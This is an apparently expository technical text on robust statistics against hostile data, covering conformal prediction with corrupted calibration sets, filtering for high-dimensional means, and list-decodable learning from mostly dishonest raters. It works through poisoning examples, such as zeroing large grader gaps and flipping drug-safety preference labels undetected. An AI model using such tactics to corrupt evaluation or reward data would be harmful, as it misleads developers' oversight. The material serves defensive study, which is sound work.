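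The interval can shrink only because some honest ratings fall in the tails. If the true mean is θ, about 2.3% of honest ratings are below θ − 2, and Huber contamination cannot remove them. If at most 5% of ratings are hostile, at least 2.2% of all ratings must then be below θ − 2. Adding 2 to the value that has 2.2% of the ratings below it therefore gives a lower limit for θ, apart from sampling error. The highest ratings give an upper limit in the same way. Luo and Gao combine many such limits, using cut-offs progressively further into the tails, and show that no other method does better by more than a constant factor. The method works only if the shape of the honest distribution is known, and human ratings rarely follow a normal curve that far out.

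Even a less capable adversary makes the interval substantially longer. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) study an adversary who can shift the average of some measurements but cannot control the random noise added to each. If the size of the noise is also unknown, no such interval can be shorter than order n^(−1/8), so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the length by less than half. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) extends the approach to single coefficients in a regression, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) extends it to means with many coordinates.

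### Thresholds set from corrupted calibration data

Evaluators also use checked examples to decide how far to trust a prediction. Suppose that an automated grader gives each response a mark from 0 to 100, and that an evaluator wants a range that will contain an expert's mark 90% of the time. Conformal prediction finds this range from a calibration set, here 1,000 responses that both the automated grader and an expert have marked. The evaluator computes the gap between the two marks for each response and sorts the gaps. In the split version of the method, which Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, describe, the threshold is the gap with rank

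⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where α is the permitted error and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 1,000 and α = 10% this is rank 901. If the 901st smallest gap is 12 points and the automated grader gives a new response 70, the range is 58 to 82.

The guarantee holds for any grader and any distribution of gaps. It needs only exchangeability, which means the new response is equally likely to take any place in the sorted order. But it holds only on average over responses, so coverage could be much lower for drug questions than for cooking questions.

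An adversary who wants the automated grader to look reliable could replace the 20 largest gaps with zeros. The gap at rank 901 in the altered file would then be the one at rank 881 in the original, so the range would be too narrow and contain the expert's mark only 88% of the time. The evaluator can prevent this by using rank 921. Replacing k gaps can raise the rank of the original 901st gap by at most k, so with k = 20 the new threshold is at least as large as the original one, whatever the replacements are. The drawback is a wider range, which contains the expert's mark 92% of the time if the data is unaltered and 94% if the adversary instead replaces the 20 smallest gaps with huge ones.

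*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) treats this as the optimisation problem of finding the most cautious threshold that any permitted set of k changes could have hidden. If the adversary can replace gaps freely, the threshold must move k ranks. If the adversary can only flip labels or make small changes to inputs, it may do less harm, and the threshold may not need to move as far.

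The correction fails when the rank it requires exceeds the number of calibration gaps. With 100 of 1,000 gaps replaced, it would require rank 1,001, so the only safe range is the whole scale. Stricter guarantees fail with fewer replacements. For a 1% error level, the starting rank is 991, so ten hostile entries are enough to make the guarantee useless. An evaluator who wants 99% reliability therefore needs calibration data with less than 1% corruption.

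Huber contamination again does less harm than replacement. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that it raises the error rate from α to at most α/(1 − ε), so with ε = 2% a 10% error rate becomes at most 10.2%. This is because honest items make up a share 1 − ε of the mixture, so their error rate can't exceed the overall rate divided by 1 − ε. To restore the 10% limit, the evaluator runs the method at an error level of α(1 − ε) = 9.8%, which moves the threshold from rank 901 to rank 903, compared with rank 921 for protection against free replacement at the same ε.

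Zhang, Zhang and He (October 2026) proved in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* that this correction is the best possible. For any error level above α(1 − ε), they constructed a case in which honest items get less than the promised coverage even with a large calibration set.

Their main result is the exact worst case for the length of the range when the calibration set is very large. An adversary can achieve it by giving all the hostile items the same gap. Suppose the honest errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the permitted error is 10%. The honest threshold is then 1.64. An adversary can lower it to 1.62 or raise it to 1.94 with 5% contamination, and can raise it to 2.54 with 9%. At 10% there is no upper limit. A hostile minority that only adds data can therefore make the range uselessly wide but can hardly make it too narrow. Zhang and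 colleagues also tested milder contamination, such as shifted averages and noisier measurements, on Abalone, a standard regression dataset. It mostly did less damage than the worst case.

Clarkson and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. If the bad items tend to have larger gaps than the good ones, the range still contains the truth as often as promised, however much of the data is bad. Careless labelling often has this effect. On CIFAR-10N, an image dataset with real labelling mistakes, the standard method included the right label considerably more often than required. An adversary who wants to create false confidence has to submit unusually small gaps. These look like excellent work, so a filter that removes only suspiciously bad entries would miss them.

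*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) gives a method that protects individual outputs, whereas moving the threshold protects average coverage. The paper studies image classifiers, for which conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels. The method assigns each calibration image to a group using a fixed function of the image, so the order of the data doesn't matter. It computes a separate threshold and label set from each group, and the final set contains the labels that appear in enough of the groups' sets. Adding an image, deleting one or changing its label affects only one group, so an adversary who makes r such changes can alter the label sets from at most r groups.

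The main experiment used 1,000 calibration images in 22 groups, with a 10% error level. At these settings, the voting rule requires a label to appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. A label that appears in all 22 therefore stays in after losing up to four votes, and one that appears in only two stays out after gaining up to 15. The measured certificates follow this pattern. With four poisoned images, more than 93% of the label sets provably lost no label, and with 15, more than 87% provably gained none. The method reduced performance only slightly on clean data, where the sets contained the right label 90.2% of the time and had 0.94 labels on average (some were empty).

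Four images in 1,000 is only 0.4% of the data. Moving the threshold to rank 921 allows for 2% corruption, but it does not protect the output for any particular image. The voting method gives more protection with more groups, but the calibration set has to grow in proportion. At a 10% error level, each group needs at least nine images, plus one for every poisoned image the certificate is meant to cover.

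None of these corrections helps when the calibration data are free of tampering but the conditions of use differ from those during calibration. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports an experiment in which four language models answered questions on their own, and the experimenters used those answers to set a threshold for 90% coverage. When the models answered after seeing peers unanimously give a wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%, a much larger loss than the two points that 20 forged entries caused in the grading example.

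## Estimating a mean in many dimensions with a corrupted minority

Failure rates and ratings are single numbers, but developers also average vectors, which are lists of numbers. A corrupted minority can do far more damage to the average when the lists are long. Each training step, for example, averages gradients. A gradient describes how to change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on one example, with one entry for each parameter. Diakonikolas and Kane show how to turn any efficient robust method for averaging vectors into a robust method for fitting models.

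Researchers also average activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes a text. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a widely used technique that subtracts the mean activation over texts that don't show some behaviour from the mean over texts that do. The difference is a direction researchers can use to steer the model. If raters decide which texts show the behaviour, hostile raters can move both means. Evaluators who score each response for accuracy, tone and caution also average vectors, though these have only three dimensions.

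Below, d is the number of coordinates, n is the number of data points, and the error is the straight-line distance between the estimated mean and the true one.

### Small shifts in every coordinate

Suppose the vectors have d = 1,000 coordinates, each honest vector's coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and ε = 10% of the vectors are hostile. A typical honest vector is about 1 away from the true mean in each coordinate, so its distance from the mean is about √1,000 ≈ 31.6.

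The adversary makes every hostile vector exactly 1 higher than the true mean in every coordinate. No single coordinate looks suspicious, because about 16% of honest values are even higher. Each hostile vector is also 31.6 from the true mean, the same distance as a typical honest vector. But the hostile vectors are all shifted in the same direction, so they raise the average by 0.1 in every coordinate, and the total error is 0.1 × 31.6 ≈ 3.2. In general, this attack causes an error of ε√d.

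Discarding the vectors farthest from the corrupted average makes the estimate worse, because it removes only honest ones. The hostile vectors have pulled the average towards them, so they are 28.5 away from it, while honest vectors are about 31.8 away.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't help either. Each median is 0.14 too high, as in the earlier example with 10% extreme ratings. Over 1,000 coordinates, these errors combine to an error of 4.4, which is larger than the plain mean's 3.2. Diakonikolas and Kane note that most natural ways of extending the median to many dimensions, including the geometric median, can have errors of order ε√d.

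Suppose the true difference between two mean activations has length 2. An error of 3.2 in one of the means could reverse the direction that researchers extract. The best practical algorithms have errors of order ε√log(1/ε), which is about 0.15 here and could turn the direction by only about four degrees. The problem is mild for short vectors. With five attributes, ε√d is 0.22, so an evaluator who scores only a few attributes loses little by taking a separate median for each.

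### The filtering algorithm

The attack is easy to see along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates rise together. Honest vectors still have variance 1 in that direction, but the hostile ones are 31.6 standard deviations from the true mean, which raises the variance of the whole dataset there to about 91. The analyst can compute this direction from the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix's top eigenvector is the direction in which the data vary most, and its largest eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.

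The filter uses this repeatedly:

1. Discard any points that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points, and find the direction of largest variance.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would show, stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its distance from the centre along that direction.
5. Remove the points with extreme scores, or reduce their weight, and go back to step 2.

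In the example, one round removes all the hostile vectors. The adversary could instead split them into ten groups of 1%, each pushing in a different perpendicular direction. The largest variance would then be only about 11, and the filter might need several rounds. But the error before filtering would be 1.0 instead of 3.2, because perpendicular shifts add up to less than shifts in the same direction.

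Step 5 needs care because honest data also contain extreme points. When the honest data are normally distributed, the filter looks for a cut-off with several times more points beyond it than expected under a normal distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that such a cut-off exists whenever the variance is too large, and that fewer than a third of the points beyond it are honest, so every round removes more corrupted points than honest ones.

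If the analyst knows only a limit on the variance, the filter has no normal curve to compare the data with, so it removes points at random. It considers the ε share of points farthest out along the chosen direction and removes each with a probability proportional to its squared distance. On average, it removes at least as many hostile points as honest ones. A single run can remove more honest points than hostile ones, but with probability at least two thirds, the total share of honest points removed stays below a fixed multiple of ε. The filter always removes the most extreme point, so the procedure must end.

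The filter will usually leave some corrupted points in the data. If an adversary scatters points in random directions at the usual distance, they may be indistinguishable from genuine ones, but they do little harm because their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

### Why a small variance means a small error

To shift the mean by Δ, a hostile fraction ε of the data must lie an average of Δ/ε from the true mean in the direction of the shift. This adds about Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. With ε = 10%, a shift of 0.5 requires an average distance of 5 and raises the variance from 1 to at least 3.15, which the filter will detect. A shift of 0.1 requires an average distance of only 1 and can leave the variance at 0.99, which the filter will not detect.

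The argument works only if the honest points themselves behave predictably, even after an adversary has deleted some of them. Diakonikolas and Kane express this as a stability condition. A set of honest points with true mean μ is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every direction v and every subset containing at least a 1 − ε share of the points,

|average of v·(x − μ)| ≤ δ

|average of (v·(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ δ²/ε

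Here v has length 1 and v·(x − μ) is the position of point x along v, measured from the true mean. The inequalities mean that deleting any ε share of the honest points moves the mean by at most δ and changes the variance by at most δ²/ε. For a perfect normal distribution and ε = 10%, the worst deletion for the mean removes 10% from one tail and moves the mean by 0.195. The worst deletion for the variance removes 5% from each tail and lowers the variance to 0.62. Both inequalities then hold with δ = 0.195.

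Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the honest set is stable and the corrupted dataset has variance at most 1 + λ in every direction, the error of its ordinary mean is at most a constant times

δ + √(ελ)

The proof splits the dataset into its honest and hostile parts. If D is the distance between the means of the two parts, the variance of the whole dataset along the line joining them is

(1 − ε) × honest variance + ε × hostile variance + ε(1 − ε)D²

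The variance of the hostile points can't be negative, and stability prevents the variance of the honest points from being much below 1. So if the total variance is small, D must be small too. The hostile points pull the overall mean away from the honest points' mean by only εD.

For example, suppose the filter stops when the largest variance is 1.21. With ε = 10% and an honest variance of 0.62, D can be at most 2.7, so the hostile points pull the mean by at most 0.27. Deleting honest points can add up to another 0.195, so the total error is less than 0.5. This limit holds for an adversary who can replace points freely, and it doesn't depend on the dimension d.

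An analyst can compute the variance of the corrupted dataset but can't check that the honest part is stable without knowing which points are honest. The certificate therefore depends on the assumption that the honest part is stable.

### Error rates and sample sizes

Before 2016, the known estimators had either errors that grew with √d or running times that grew exponentially with d. That year, two groups independently found estimators that avoided both problems. One group, Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart, introduced the filter and a slower method based on convex optimisation, and proved error bounds that don't depend on d.

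Lai, Rao and Vempala's method repeatedly halves the number of dimensions, d. Once the analyst has removed extreme points, the total variance is close to d, so at least half of the directions have a variance close to 1 or lower. The ordinary mean is accurate in those directions, and the method repeats on the others. With 1,000 dimensions, this takes about ten rounds. The method's error is larger than the filter's by a factor of √log d, about 2.6 in this case.

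The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Honest data | Method | Error | Error if d = 1,000 and ε = 10% | Data points needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Mean after removing distant points | ε√d | 3.2 | No number removes this error |
| Normal | Tukey median | ε | 0.10 | d/ε² = 100,000 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, known covariance | Filter | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 | d/ε² = 100,000 |
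| Variance at most σ² in every direction | Filter | σ√ε | 0.32σ | (d/ε) log d ≈ 69,000 |

For the honest data in the last two rows, no method can improve on the filter's error by more than a constant factor. The error is larger in the last row because bounded variance still allows a few honest points to be very far from the mean, and an adversary can delete or imitate them.

Many real datasets are too small for these guarantees. With 10,000 data points and 1,000 coordinates, sampling error alone is about √(d/n) = 0.32, about twice the 0.15 due to the adversary. The gradients of a large language model have billions of coordinates, far more than the number of preference pairs.

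However, the number of coordinates can overstate the difficulty. In *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021) proved a bound that depends on the effective dimension, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction. If activations have 4,000 coordinates but an effective dimension of 50, then by the formula in the last row, the filter would need about 2,000 data points instead of 330,000. They also showed that requiring high confidence adds little error. With 100,000 data points and σ = 1, allowing only a one-in-a-million chance of failure adds about 0.01, again leaving out constants.

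The first version of the filter was impractical because its proofs required far more data than the table shows, and a straightforward implementation often failed to remove any outliers. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) reduced the required sample to roughly the sizes in the table. It also tuned the cut-off automatically, searching for one that removes a fraction between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points.

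They tested this version on simulated data with ε = 10%, between 100 and 400 coordinates, and 1,000 data points per coordinate. The filter's error was almost identical to that of averaging only the honest points, while the errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median and distance-based pruning all grew with the number of coordinates. The hostile data came from several fixed distributions, so the experiment doesn't show how the tuned filter would perform against an adversary who had studied it.

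The other obstacle was speed, since filtering can take on the order of nd² operations, or 10^11 for 100,000 vectors with 1,000 coordinates, while an ordinary average takes about nd, or 10^8. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) gave an algorithm that takes about nd operations, multiplied by logarithmic factors and a power of 1/ε. The algorithm starts with a guess at the mean and looks for weights on the data points that make the spread around the guess as small as possible. If the smallest spread is low, the weighted average is a good estimate. If it is high, the solution to a paired optimisation problem gives a direction in which to move the guess, and the new guess is closer to the mean by a constant factor.

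### The Tukey median and the cost of computation

The Tukey median, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, extends the ordinary median to many dimensions. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through it leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. A hostile minority that makes up a fraction ε of the data can change the share on either side of any cut by at most ε, so for normally distributed data it can move the Tukey median only by an amount of order ε in any direction.

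Finding this point means considering every direction. The problem is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all datasets, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related estimator with the same accuracy, but the number of directions it checks grows exponentially with d. If that number were 2^d, it would check about 10^301 directions for data with 1,000 coordinates. Faster approximations exist, but they get less accurate as d grows.

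The filter is fast, but its error for normal data is larger than the Tukey median's by a factor of √log(1/ε). If the adversary can only add points, as in Huber contamination, a more elaborate filter closes this gap in polynomial time, achieving an error of order ε. If the adversary can also replace honest points, researchers have proved that no statistical query algorithm, which sees the data only through averages, can achieve that error in polynomial time. The proof doesn't rule out other kinds of fast algorithm. The factor is small in practice, about 1.5 when ε is 10% and 2.6 when it is 0.1%.

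### Confidence sets when ε is unknown

The cost of computation is much higher when an analyst wants a region that provably contains the true mean and doesn't know ε. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* studies this problem for normal data under Huber contamination of at most 5%. Leaving out constants, the smallest possible diameters are

ε known: √(d/n) + ε

ε unknown: 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

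With 1,000 coordinates, 100,000 data points and 1% contamination, these come to 0.11 and 0.93. Increasing the sample to a billion points would reduce the first term of the second formula only from 0.47 to 0.27.

To construct the set that achieves the second diameter, one applies Luo and Gao's one-dimensional idea, which uses the tails of the honest distribution, in every direction and keeps only the points that satisfy all the resulting limits. This takes exponential time. The paper proves that a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a number of data points of order d^m, up to a constant in the exponent, to reach a diameter of order 1/√m. If all the constants were 1, a diameter of 0.5 would require m = 4, and d^m would be a trillion data points when d is 1,000.

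The paper also gives an algorithm that roughly matches this limit. It starts from a robust estimate and tries to reweight the data so that its averages, variances and higher moments match those of a normal distribution centred on the estimate. The more data it has to discount to get a match, the wider the region it reports. The algorithm shows how fast the region can shrink, but its constants make it unusable. A radius below 1 requires m to be at least 488 by the published formula, and therefore 1,000^488 data points.

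As with failure rates, accurate estimation is still possible. Polynomial-time algorithms can estimate the mean with an error of the best possible order, even when ε is unknown.

### Adversaries with less control

Under the contamination models considered so far, some error remains no matter how much data the analyst collects. Two weaker models allow consistency, meaning the error goes to zero as the sample grows.

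In mean-shift contamination, the adversary chooses the centre of each corrupted data point but can't control the random noise around it. For example, one vendor's raters might apply a harsher rubric but otherwise vary just as much as everyone else. The noise then has the same distribution for every data point, and an analyst who knows that distribution can mathematically remove its effect. With enough data, this leaves a sharp spike at the true mean, containing at least a 1 − ε share of the data, plus the centres the adversary chose.

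*Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for estimating a mean in many dimensions under mean-shift contamination with normal noise. It works for contamination of up to 49% and doesn't require the true level as an input. The number of data points it needs grows very quickly with the desired accuracy. For an error of τ in d dimensions, the number is about d/τ² plus a term of the form 2^(c/τ²), where c is a constant.

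How quickly the required sample size grows as the target error τ shrinks depends on the shape of the noise. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, showed that normal noise requires a sample of roughly d × e^(c(ε/τ)²). If c were 1, the exponential factor would be about 55 for an error of half of ε and about 70 billion for a fifth of ε. Noise with sharper features is much easier to undo. In one dimension with uniform noise, which has hard edges, a sample of order 1/τ is enough. For some very smooth noise distributions, consistent estimation is impossible because the noise destroys all the fine detail.

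Mean-shift contamination models systematic bias reasonably well but sabotage poorly. In the attack on 1,000 coordinates, every hostile vector was identical, which an adversary can achieve by submitting scripted ratings. The guarantee then no longer applies, because the adversary controls the noise as well as the centre.

In the other model, realizable contamination, the adversary may hide each data point with a probability that depends on its value but never exceeds ε. For example, a quality checker might reject up to 10% of the responses with any given score. This is weaker than the subtractive contamination described earlier, where the checker could delete every example of one kind of response as long as total deletions stayed within the limit.

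The limit makes consistency possible because hiding data can't disguise a shift in the mean far out in the tails. If two normal distributions have means 0.05 apart, their densities are almost equal near the centre, but the ratio between them grows steadily further out. Hiding 10% of the points can reduce a density to no less than 0.9 times its original value. Beyond about 2.1 standard deviations, the two densities differ by more than that, so an estimator can use the tails to identify the true distribution. The same argument works even if the adversary can hide most of the data.

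Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, found a large gap in this model between the amount of data needed in principle and the amount needed for efficient computation. With d = 1,000 coordinates, ε = 10% and a target error of 0.05, roughly 450,000 points contain enough information, if all constants are 1. Known methods that need so few points take time exponential in d. The paper proves that statistical query algorithms must use either an exponential number of queries or a sample that grows like d^k. In this example k is about 4.4, which means more than 10^13 points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The gap matters only to an analyst who needs an error well below ε, since existing robust methods are efficient for larger errors.

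### How much must the analyst know about honest data?

The filter stops when the largest variance is close to the value expected from clean data, so the analyst needs to know that value. For n clean points with d coordinates and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest observed variance is about (1 + √(d/n))². It exceeds 1 because the filter picks the direction that happens to vary most. The value is 1.21 with 1,000 coordinates and 100,000 points, and 4 with as many coordinates as points.

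Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested the filter on 500 simulated data points with 500 coordinates and 10% corruption. The standard filter stops only when the largest variance falls below about 1.7. This threshold ignores d/n, the ratio of coordinates to data points, and is far too low for such a small sample, so the filter kept deleting uncorrupted points. Its average error was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary mean. Correcting the threshold for d/n reduced the error to 1.07, about the same as averaging the uncorrupted points alone. However, the corrected threshold is about 6, which weakens the certificate, since corrupted points could shift the mean by roughly 0.75 without triggering the filter.

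Underestimating the spread of the honest data causes the same kind of failure. When Anderson and Phillips didn't give the filter the true variance, one robust method of estimating it often produced values much too low, and the filter failed catastrophically. Overestimates are safer because the analyst can reduce them by first removing very large outliers. In their main experiments, Anderson and Phillips rescaled the data using the ordinary total variance, which worked well when the true variance was the same in every direction.

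Estimating the whole covariance matrix robustly takes about d²/ε² data points, or 100 million for 1,000 coordinates and ε = 10%. An analyst who knows only that the variance is bounded can still estimate the mean with an error of order σ√ε, and Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia point out that the filter achieves this without being given σ. They also cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better without further assumptions about the covariance. σ√ε is therefore the more realistic guarantee for a developer with real feedback data. With ε = 1%, it allows an error of 0.1σ, about five times the 0.02 for data with a known covariance and normal-like tails.

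Anderson and Phillips also tested embeddings, the vectors that language and image models use to represent text and pictures. Although embeddings need not follow a normal distribution, the corrected methods could still improve considerably on the ordinary mean. But the method that did best overall consistently beat the others only when the honest data were reasonably close to normal.

Honest data can also contain small groups that differ from the majority. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues added artificial outliers to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. In the original data, a standard two-dimensional summary resembles a map of Europe, and adding the outliers destroyed that resemblance. The filter mostly restored the map but also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, so they looked like outliers. A filter could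 remove raters with unusual but honest views in the same way.

The filter can also fail in the opposite way, when a hostile group doesn't look unusual. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10,000 preference pairs concern drug interactions. Each drug pair counts as +1 if the rater chose the safer response and −1 otherwise, and every other pair counts as 0. The average is +0.046 with honest labels and −0.027 after the adversary uses its 500 labels to favour the worse response. Reversing a sign doesn't change a number's square, so the variance only rises from 0.098 to 0.099 and the filter has nothing to detect. The shift of 0.073 is about as large as σ√ε, which is 0.070 here, so the attack reverses the raters' apparent preference without violating the guarantee.

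## What a small trusted set and known rater identities make possible

The filter failed on the drug questions because the hostile labels looked like honest ones. A trusted set, which is a small sample of labels that the developer has checked, can expose such attacks. So can a record of which rater supplied each label. In some settings, these tools help even when most raters are hostile.

### When honest raters are a minority

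Suppose only 200 of 1,000 raters are honest, so the honest share of the data, α, is 20%. The adversary can split the other 800 into four groups of 200 and have each group behave exactly as honest raters would if the truth were different. If the honest group gives a response 7 out of 10 on average, the others might average 1, 3, 5 and 9, with the same spread. As in the earlier example with half the ratings altered, a method that returns one answer has to guess which group is honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a version for raters who score many items, in which the dishonest raters copy the honest raters' scores but shuffle which item each score belongs to.

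In list-decodable learning, the method instead returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. The list needs about 1/α entries. In the example it needs at least five, because the adversary can present five equally plausible groups. It doesn't need many more, because each plausible answer must fit an α share of the data, and answers that are far apart can't have much of that data in common. If at least half of each answer's share fits no other answer, there can be at most 2/α answers, which is ten here.

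Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, gave an efficient algorithm for means of vectors whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. It returns a list of order 1/α means, one of which has an error of at most about

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

At α = 20%, this is 3.4σ, ignoring constants. That is much closer to the mean than a typical honest vector, which can be 31.6σ away when there are 1,000 coordinates. The algorithm gives every data point its own estimate and forces all the estimates to fit inside a small ellipse. It removes points that stretch the ellipse too much, treating them as outliers. It then clusters the remaining estimates and repeats these steps on each cluster.

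The general version of the theorem covers many kinds of model fitting, but it guarantees almost nothing for reward models. For logistic regression, the method behind the Bradley–Terry fit, it bounds the excess loss by a quantity of order 1/√α, or 2.2 at α = 20%. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of only 0.69, so even that model would satisfy the bound. Charikar and colleagues themselves call the bound essentially vacuous.

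### Choosing from the list with trusted labels

The same paper introduced semi-verified learning, in which the analyst has a large untrusted dataset and a few trusted points from the same distribution as the honest data. The analyst uses the untrusted data to produce the list, then uses the trusted points to pick an entry from it. The number of trusted points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose each entry is a rule for predicting which response an expert prefers. If the right rule agrees with 90% of trusted labels and each wrong one agrees with at most 60%, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 100 trusted labels are enough to pick the right rule out of five with 95% confidence, and about 220 are enough for a list of 1,000.

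Because long lists are easy to search, a longer list would be useful if it contained a more accurate answer. Earlier methods for normally distributed data had errors of at least order √log(1/α) standard deviations. They looked for a subset of the data that overlapped with the honest points, and such a subset can be badly unrepresentative. For example, the top 20% of a normal distribution has a mean 1.4 standard deviations above the mean of the whole distribution.

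Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that any error τ is achievable with a list of size

exp(O(log²(1/α)/τ²))

They also proved that no method can do better, apart from the constant in the exponent. The list's size doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, d. Picking an entry from the list then takes about log(list size)/τ² trusted points, whereas estimating the mean from trusted points alone takes about d/τ². The table uses α = 20% and d = 1,000, and sets all constants to 1.

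| Target error τ | Entries in the list | Trusted points, with the list | Trusted points, without untrusted data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 32,000 | 41 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 10^112 | 26,000 | 100,000 |

The saving is large for rough estimates and disappears at an error of about 0.05. But by the same formulas, the efficient algorithm needs more than 10^31 untrusted data points for an error of 0.5. It also assumes that the honest data are normal with a known covariance. For now the result matters mainly because it shows that the poor accuracy of earlier lists was not inherent in the problem.

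Sometimes the untrusted data aren't worth using at all. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, studied datasets in which the analyst knows each point's probability of being corrupt. For averages of bounded quantities, such as failure rates, they proved that the best achievable squared error is, up to constants, the smallest value over all cut-offs t of

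1/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of points whose corruption probability is at most t. Suppose an evaluator has 200 trusted verdicts and 10,000 others that are each corrupt with probability 10%. The trusted verdicts alone give 0.005, and using everything gives 0.010, so the evaluator should ignore the other 10,000. If their corruption probability were 5%, using everything would give 0.0026, and they would be worth including. If most of them were hostile, they would add essentially nothing.

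The answer changes for vectors, because Chaudhuri and colleagues' upper bound for normal data with d coordinates replaces 1/N(t) with d/N(t). With 1,000 coordinates, the bound is 5 for the 200 trusted points alone, which is too large to be useful, but adding 10,000 points with 10% corruption reduces it to 0.11. Untrusted data are therefore most valuable when there are many coordinates to estimate. The best possible rates for semi-verified learning in many dimensions are still an open problem.

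### Crowds in which most raters are unreliable

Steinhardt and colleagues applied these ideas to a manager who uses mostly unreliable raters to find the best items in a large collection, such as the top 10% of responses. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are better, so they form a cluster containing an α share of all raters. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist. The manager rates a few random items personally and keeps the raters who agree best with those ratings.

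Two raters will seldom have scored the same item, so the algorithm assumes that a complete table of every rater's scores for every item would contain only a few distinct patterns. It tolerates collusion and honest raters who are harsher than others. The number of ratings needed per person doesn't grow with the size of the collection, but it is huge. With α = 20%, a target of the top 10% and an allowed quality loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas give about 1,000 ratings for the manager and 12.5 million for each rater, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The manager's figure is close to the best possible, but the raters' figure probably isn't. For comparison, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from all their annotators combined for Community Alignment, a public preference dataset.

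A developer who can send the same item to many raters needs far less from each of them. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) gives a method that works even if 80% of raters are hostile. Suppose the honest 20% make mistakes 1% of the time. A wrong answer can then get at most 80.2% of the votes, so any answer with more support must be right. If support is lower, at least 19.8% of raters gave the other answer, and one trusted label shows which side was wrong. The developer drops the raters on that side and continues. Unless the hostile raters answer correctly, a substantial share of them is dropped each time the developer checks.

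The number of trusted labels needed doesn't grow with the dataset, and the method also works for comparisons between two items. But the theorem requires honest raters to err less than α/16 of the time, which is 1.25% here. That might be realistic for factual verdicts with a clear rubric, but not for preferences, where 27% of honest raters can disagree with the majority when the reward gap is 1.

How small can the honest share be? Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found the exact limit for yes-or-no items when each rater judges r random items and honest raters err independently with probability p. Recovery is possible if

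α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

If each rater judges ten items and honest raters make no errors, any honest share above one in 1,024 is enough to narrow the possible answer sheets to a few. Ten items have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If exactly one rater in 1,024 is honest, the hostile raters can make every pattern equally common, which leaves no information in the data. If the honest share is any larger, at least one pattern must be rarer than one in 1,024, and the analyst can rule it out. The analyst repeats this for every set of ten items, then uses trusted items to choose among the few answer sheets that remain. If honest raters have a 27% error rate, the honest share must be above one in 44. The method needs about n^r raters for n items with r items per rater, which is 10^30 raters for 1,000 items and r = 10.

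### Many labels from each rater

Rater identities are more useful in practice when hostile raters are a minority. Suppose ε = 10% of raters are hostile and a developer wants to know how often honest raters prefer the more cautious of two responses. The true share is near 50%.

If each rater supplies one label, the error can't be much less than ε. The cautious response gets 50% of the votes if 55.6% of honest raters prefer it and every hostile rater votes against it, or if 44.4% of honest raters prefer it and every hostile rater votes for it. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 5.6 points in one of the two cases, even with unlimited raters.

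If each rater labels k = 100 pairs, honest raters' shares of votes for the cautious response cluster around the true share with a standard deviation of 5 points. A hostile rater who always votes for the cautious response is ten standard deviations away and easy to spot. One trying to avoid detection might vote for it as much as 60% of the time, but if all the hostile raters do this, they move the average by only one point. The developer can limit their influence without identifying them by taking the median of the raters' shares.

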